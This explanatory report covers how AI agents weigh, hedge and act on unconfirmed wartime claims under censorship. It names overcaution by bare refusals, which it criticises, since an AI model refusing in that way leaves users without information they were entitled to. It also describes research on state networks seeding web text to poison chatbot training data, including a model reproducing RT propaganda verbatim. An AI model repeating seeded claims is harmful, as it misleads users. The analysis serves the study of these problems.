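DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A page in the archive may not reach a model, because developers filter the text. DFRLab gave an older open model the first sentence of an article by Russia's RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But the model couldn't reproduce text from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Most of the Pravda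 network's pages were too recent for this test.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 responses. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network, usually with a warning about the claim. Nearly all those citations came from prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers blame data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for grouping responses that repeated false claims with responses that flagged them as false.

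Their low figures are reasonable evidence that ordinary users of those chatbots rarely saw these claims in 2025. The concentration on obscure topics is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because seeded text should work best where it has little competition. Lawfare describes how disinformation can exploit these gaps, known as data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target them. An invented story also creates its own data void, because honest reporters have nothing to write about it until somebody debunks it.

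The evidence of intent also differs between cases. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story. They studied state media in general, which governments publish mostly for human audiences.

Wartime censorship also creates data voids about real events. An agent may find the state agency's version of the power station strike everywhere because somebody planted it or because police silenced everyone else.

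### When the prior and the search results agree

State control can bias an agent's prior and its search results in the same direction. Suppose a government has insisted for years that its army doesn't attack power stations, and has jailed people who wrote otherwise. A model trained on the resulting text might start with a 3% prior that the army attacked one, when better information would support 10%. The agent then searches and finds only the army's denial. If it halves the odds because of the denial, its estimate falls to about 1.5%.

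The search results seem to confirm what the model learned in training, but the same government influenced both. If the army would deny 95% of false reports and 90% of true ones, an agent that gave a report a 10% chance of being true should lower that to only about 9.5% after a denial.

The same mistake can make an agent too confident that a claim is true. Suppose the state agency's report of a hit has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a newer model was trained on that report. If the agent counts the model's recall and the search result as two reports, its estimate of the probability of a hit rises from 10% to 20%. It should rise only to 14%, because both came from the agency.

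An agent usually can't inspect its training text, but it can take its prior from evidence with a known origin, such as a count of earlier strikes that satellite images confirmed. A developer can also switch off search and ask the model for its prior in several languages. Large differences between the answers suggest that at least one is unreliable, but similar answers don't prove that the prior is sound, because Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese text affected answers in other languages too.

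### What searching in several languages can repair

Searching in more languages can find reports that an English search misses, such as the Hindi article about Indian sailors in the February audit of six chatbots. It may also find an admission that a government made to its own public but left out of its English statements. In Gazzetta's test, every model moved towards the Iranian state's account when the prompt used the state's vocabulary, so an agent should search for the station's name and the date, and avoid both sides' slogans.

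But no search can find reports that censorship prevented. In the earlier estimate of about 22% coverage, the agent's search had a 60% chance of finding a published report. If searching in more languages raised that chance to 90%, coverage would rise to 32%. Even a perfect search couldn't raise coverage above 36%, the chance that an outlet had published anything.

The reports that it does find in different languages may also share an origin, or come from outlets that the same government funds.

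An agent also cannot remove a model's bias by averaging its answers across languages. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) found that the direction and size of the shift between languages depend on the model. In its tests of strategic advice, Llama 4 could become more coercive in Turkish than in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could become more cooperative. If a model gives a death toll of 100 in Hebrew and 134 in Arabic, the agent has no particular reason to believe the average, 117. It should find out who first published each figure and how they counted the deaths.

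## How to word a hedge and when to act on an unconfirmed report

An agent that has traced a claim to its origin and estimated how likely it is to be true still has to explain both in a few sentences, often to someone who is frightened or in a hurry. It may also have to decide whether to act, for example by warning a traveller, before anyone can confirm the claim.

### What a useful hedge contains

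A hedge is wording that tells readers how far, and on whose word, they should believe a statement. A useful one answers five questions:

- Who says so, and what do they gain if people believe it?
- Do the other reports depend on them?
- What could nobody check, and why not?
- How probable is the claim?
- When did the agent last look?

People often leave out why nobody could check the claim. Without that reason, readers can't tell whether the lack of confirmation should make them doubt it. Stating the time matters because people share screenshots of answers, and an answer that was right when it was written may be badly wrong a few days later.

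Readers can't answer any of these questions from an empty hedge. "These reports are unverified and the situation is still developing" would fit any claim about any war, so a reader can't tell whether the agent thinks the claim is 14% or 80% likely.

False balance is harder to spot, because every sentence in it may be true. Suppose someone asked an agent in July who struck the school in Minab, and it answered that Iran blamed the United States while President Trump had said it was Iran. That answer reports both governments accurately, but it leaves out all the evidence that made American responsibility more than 99% likely. The same kind of answer about the Al-Ahli hospital explosion would have been much fairer on the first night, because there was little other evidence.

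If an agent gives a bare refusal, such as "I can't discuss ongoing conflicts", users can't tell whether it found nothing, found something it doubts, or isn't allowed to answer. They will probably look elsewhere, and may find the state agency's claim with no hedge.

### Three answers about one strike

The following answers are about an invented strike on an invented power station, Darvan. The user has a sister nearby and wants to know whether a missile hit it. On the first morning, the only source is the state news agency:

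> Based on what I could find by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, I think there is about an 80% chance that something hit the Darvan power station and close to a 50% chance that an American missile hit it. The only source is the state news agency, whose government is at war with the United States. It reported early this morning that an American missile hit the station and killed 30 workers, and the twelve articles I found all repeat that report. Nobody else has been able to check it, because the internet is down and police arrest people who film strike sites. The reported death toll could be far too high or too low.

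The next day, investigators geolocate a video:

> The turbine hall was almost certainly hit (about 97%). A video that appeared last night shows a hole in its roof. Investigators matched the chimneys and the road to satellite images of Darvan, and I found no copy of the video from before this week. The video doesn't show what hit the roof. Only the state agency says it was an American missile, which I think is about 60% likely. The agency is still the only source for the report of 30 deaths, and reporters can't get to the site. This is what I could find by noon on Wednesday.

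On Friday, the United States concedes part of the claim:

> Yes. The Pentagon said today that one of its missiles hit the Darvan power station by mistake. It had good reason to deny this, so I'd treat it as settled (about 99%). The Pentagon didn't say whether anybody died. The figure of 30 deaths still comes only from the state agency, and nobody has published a list of names. I think there's about a 30% chance the true number is close to 30. This is what I could find by 6 p.m. on Friday.

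Each answer addresses the user's question first. The hedges change with the evidence, and by Friday only the death toll needs one. An agent would be wrong to still call the strike "unverified" on Friday, or to take the Pentagon's statement as confirmation of the 30 deaths. If the chance that a hit killed about 30 people was 30% throughout, the probability that the agency's whole sentence was true rose only from 14% to 17% and then to 30%.

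A phone alert has no room for all this. "State agency says missile hit Darvan power station; nobody else can check yet" keeps the most important parts. It names the source first, so readers still see it if the phone cuts the line short.

### Whether readers take in a hedge

Research suggests that readers are less likely to remember a claim and forget its hedge than some editors fear, although none of that research concerns war reports.

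In 2020, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. They noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure only slightly. A vague verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. Readers are therefore unlikely to stop believing an agent because it writes "about 80%".

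In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This is a reason for an agent to write "I think there is about an 80% chance" instead of "it is unclear".

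Placement probably also matters, since printing a range beside a probability word helped readers much more than putting it behind a link. A caveat in the sixth paragraph, like the one Meta AI gave in NPR's test, would come too late for many readers.

### How models report documents that disagree

Models don't reliably write such hedges on their own. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of open-domain questions bring up contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. Many older accuracy measures miss these conflicts because they count a claim as supported if at least one document supports it.

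ConflictScore measures the problem with software that splits a response into small claims and marks whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, and lower is better. A second score measures how lopsided the disagreement is by averaging the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim.

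A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, which favors hedged claims. If some documents recommend a vaccine for everybody and others warn people with certain allergies, the documents conflict on "everybody should have it", but they all support "most people should have it, except those with certain allergies".

The researchers first checked that software could find conflicts, using 2,293 examples from existing datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93% of them correctly. They then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 controversial topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

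| Model | No instruction about conflict | Told to hedge | Given detailed rules for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for hedges hardly changed the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's slightly worse. The scoring method may partly explain this. The detailed rules told models to attribute information, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the method splits a sentence such as "A reports X; B reports Y" into two claims and counts each as being in conflict. Readers of a war report often need that kind of sentence. A developer who trained an agent to lower its ConflictScore could discourage it from naming its sources.

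Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better. Four models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using ten web documents for each question. ConflictScore then checked their answers, and the models answered again after seeing the conflicts it had found. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 1 to 2.4 points for the other three. A general instruction to pay attention to the evidence helped less in every case. Where ConflictScore had found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed only 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

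One of the spoiled answers is worrying for wartime use. A model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after finding that several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it.

ConflictScore treats all documents equally, so copies distort it. If twelve articles repeat the state agency's claim of a hit and one reports the Pentagon's denial, only one document in thirteen contradicts the claim. That looks like near agreement, even though there are only two original sources and they disagree. Adding an initial step in which a model judges the documents' trustworthiness raised one model's accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%. For war reports, a developer would probably do better to group the documents by origin before looking for conflicts.

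### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, on 29 October 2026. It wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Those situations include most breaking news. One of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which means a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). By default, the model should approach questions objectively, but it can take a side when asked (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

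An older edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has detailed wording on contested matters. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new editions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older text is still a useful guide, although individual rules may have changed.

In that edition, OpenAI treated a refusal to discuss a polarising event as "itself a form of agenda". It also considered it a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. In one example, about Tiananmen Square, the approved answer describes the 1989 massacre and adds that China still censors discussion of it, while a rejected answer covers the square's cultural history and leaves the massacre out. A good answer about the power station likewise tells the user about the censorship.

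Another rule fits wartime less well. OpenAI told models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually go together where people can publish freely. Under censorship, a claim can be the only one accepted because police arrest anybody who disputes it, so an agent should go by the evidence.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it asks its Claude models to be calibrated, even when the evidence puts them at odds with official scientific or government bodies. It wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, but to avoid false balance and speak plainly when the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz says the broader difference is that OpenAI sets rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character.

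Both companies therefore want their models to state uncertainty honestly and not hide behind neutrality. Anthropic's wording for Claude is more directly useful when the only source is a ministry, because it includes the point that an official position can be wrong. But a model still has to judge how far to trust a particular ministry.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also change some of these defaults. In the 2025 edition, explicit instructions could override the rule against lying and the objective point of view, although OpenAI's usage policies still restrict deception. A state broadcaster could try to build an assistant that repeats its government's casualty figures without a hedge, and users might not know.

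Published rules don't show how models behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in the company's own compliance tests, but that overall figure doesn't isolate how they handle uncertain news. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That matters when a user asks why the Americans bombed a hospital but nobody has established that they did.

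### Whether to withhold unconfirmed claims

Whether an agent should report a claim before somebody confirms it depends on the claim. Some people think agents should always wait for confirmation. They argue that readers forget hedges, that a false report can start a panic or a reprisal, and that a true report can wait a day. Others reply that silence lets the censor succeed and leaves people unwarned.

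The evidence on readers gives the first group only limited support, since people do take in a clear hedge. Their argument also assumes that the user would not otherwise hear the claim. Somebody who asks whether a missile hit the Darvan power station has already heard that it might have, so silence deprives them of the hedge without protecting them from the rumour. The argument is much stronger when nobody has asked, because an agent that writes a morning news summary for a million people can introduce nearly all of them to a rumour.

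Whether it is reasonable to wait for confirmation depends on how long confirmation takes. With an open press it may take a day, but during Iran's shutdown it could take months. An agent that always waited would have said nothing about many real strikes for most of the war.

The second group's point about censors depends on who the single source is. If a nurse gets a casualty count past a roadblock, an agent that ignores her is doing what the censor wanted. But if the source is the state agency of the country that shut down the internet, the censor wanted people to read the agency's version, and repeating it without a hedge helps the censor more than silence would. The censor would least like an agent to attribute the claim and explain why nobody could check it.

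Their point about warnings is strong for dangers that are still present, such as a chlorine leak or a second wave of missiles, but weak for questions of blame, because a relative deciding whether to leave the area tonight doesn't need to know who fired.

An agent also has good reasons to withhold some details. A description of a claim's origin can identify a person. "A nurse on the night shift at the Darvan clinic" might lead police to one woman, while "a medical worker in the city" tells readers nearly as much about how she could know. Exact locations can help an attacker aim the next missile. An agent adds almost nothing to that risk by repeating a location already in twelve newspapers, but it could add a lot by working out the location of an air defence battery from a user's unpublished video.

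When a user asks, the agent should nearly always answer, leaving out only details that could get somebody hurt. When nobody has asked, it should wait longer to share an accusation than a warning.

### A threshold for acting

The same distinction between warnings and accusations applies to actions. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the harm from acting on it if it is false (a false alarm), and M the harm from not acting on it if it is true (a miss). Assume for now that a correct choice does no harm.

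The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the agent should act when p is above the threshold

p* = F / (F + M)

In words, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses. Only their ratio matters, so any unit works if both use it. The table applies this rule to three actions when the agent thinks a hit is 40% likely, as it did after the local reporter's claim.

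| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Justified at 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a traveller off the road past the station | 1 | 20 | 5% | Yes |
| Send an aid convoy by a longer route | 10 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Publish an accusation | 20 | 1 | 95% | No |

A needless warning sends the traveller on a detour, but failing to give a needed one could lead to a death. If the agent puts the probability of the hit at 40%, the expected loss is 0.6 from warning and 8 from keeping quiet. For the accusation, the expected loss is 12 from publishing and 0.4 from waiting. The agent should therefore warn the traveller and not publish the accusation, even though the probability of the hit is the same in both cases.

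These estimates of harm are guesses, but they don't have to be precise. If a miss is 5 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the warning is between 2% and 17%, well below 40%. If a false accusation is only five times as bad as a delayed true one, the threshold for the accusation is still 83%.

The agent also has to use the probability of the specific claim it is acting on. The traveller's safety depends on whether something hit the station, while an accusation against the United States also requires that it was an American missile. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance of a hit, and a 60% chance that a hit would have been American, the accusation is only 24% likely to be true.

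An agent that warned people about every 5% risk would be wrong about 19 times in 20, and its users might start to ignore it. If this raises the harm of a needless warning from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 13%. If a warning also does some harm when the claim is true, such as causing the same detour, the agent should subtract that harm from the benefit of avoiding a miss.

High thresholds are risky for an overconfident agent. Suppose only 80% of the claims it rates 96% likely are true. It would publish accusations that are false one time in five, with an expected loss of 4, compared with 0.8 for waiting.

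Whether to act on an unconfirmed report also depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A traveller bears the consequences of either trusting a false report or ignoring a true one, so the agent can give them the probability and let them decide. A false accusation hurts people who never asked the agent anything, and the user who requests it can't accept that risk on their behalf.

### Whether one more search is worth it

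An agent can nearly always search again before it acts, but another search is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose an agent believes there is a 40% chance that a missile hit the station. A new satellite image would show damage 80% of the time if one had, and would wrongly appear to show damage 10% of the time if none had. An image that shows damage would raise the agent's estimate to 84%, and one that doesn't would lower it to 13%.

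| Action | Expected cost of deciding now | Expected cost after seeing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the traveller | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reroute the convoy | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Publish the accusation | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The image wouldn't change the decision to warn the traveller, because even 13% is above the 5% threshold. If the agent waits for the image, the traveller may drive past the station before getting the warning. The image wouldn't justify the accusation either, because even 84% is below the 95% threshold, and that figure doesn't account for uncertainty about who fired the missile. To go from 40% to 95%, the agent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 30.

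For the convoy, the image changes the decision if it shows damage. Waiting for the image is worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay is less than 2.6.

Censorship makes most searches less useful. Under the blackout, another web search would find a second report only 10% of the time if the hit was real and 2% if it wasn't. That search would reduce the convoy's expected loss only from 4.0 to 3.7. An agent could run it twenty times without learning much, and would do better to look for evidence that the blackout doesn't affect, such as seismometer records.

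### Steps the agent can undo

The agent often has an option between acting fully and doing nothing, such as holding the convoy for two hours at the last safe town. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 10, stopping is justified when the probability that the report is true exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At 40%, the agent has reason to stop the convoy but not to reroute it, and the delay gives it time to get the image.

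OpenAI added a similar principle to the Spec in September 2025, when it began releasing models that take actions. Agents should keep to an agreed scope, minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and cause as little disruption as possible. In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions a view that it makes no practical difference.

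The new edition also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. This is useful in a war because a model whose training text ended in January 2026 could easily mistake a message about the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader for part of a test, and be careless with actions that affect real people.

Publishing an accusation is harder to reverse than it looks. Screenshots can keep circulating after the article is corrected, and the correction will probably reach only some of the people who saw the original. An agent can save a draft of the accusation, or send it to an editor with the sources attached, at almost no risk.

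### Keeping the origin attached

Many agents keep notes between conversations. If an agent stores "Missile hit Darvan power station, 30 dead", the note omits the source and the hedge that made the original answer honest. When the agent reads the note a week later, it may treat the claim as known fact or count the note as a second source. If the agency's report alone should raise belief from 10% to 14%, an agent that counted the report again each time it read its own note would reach 36% after reading the note three times.

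A better note would store each part of the claim separately, with its origin, the origin's interest in it, the date, a saved copy of the page and what nobody could check. It should also record how much each piece of evidence changed the agent's belief. Suppose the local reporter's story raises that belief from 10% to 40%, and she later retracts it. If the agent stored the prior and the likelihood ratio for her story, it can remove the story and go back to 10%. If it stored only "40%", it can't tell how far to lower its estimate.

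Newsroom America describes new guidance in the Spec on how models should use memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. Saved news claims need different care because they go out of date and their sources can turn out to be wrong. Developers could give these claims an expiry date, after which the agent has to search again before using them.

When a claim comes from a user, the agent should note what kind of witness they were without identifying them. "A resident who heard the explosion" is enough to weigh the claim. If notes with the person's name and address leaked, they could be imprisoned for reporting a strike.

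A claim's origin can also get lost between agents. If one agent searches, another summarises and a third writes the answer, and each keeps the attribution 90% of the time, it reaches the reader in only 73% of cases. Developers can reduce this loss by storing the origin in a separate field that software copies automatically.

Finally, an agent's answer can become another copy of the claim when users post it online and other agents find it through search engines. An agent's summary of the state agency's report adds no evidence of a hit, but a later reader may mistake it for an independent check, especially if it sounds careful. The agent can make this less likely by putting the source and the claim in the same sentence. Somebody who copies only "The state agency says a missile hit the station" also copies the source, whereas a caveat two sentences later could be left out. The agent should also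 link to the agency's original report. When it finds another AI system's summary in its search results, it should trace the claim back to its origin and give the summary no weight of its own.
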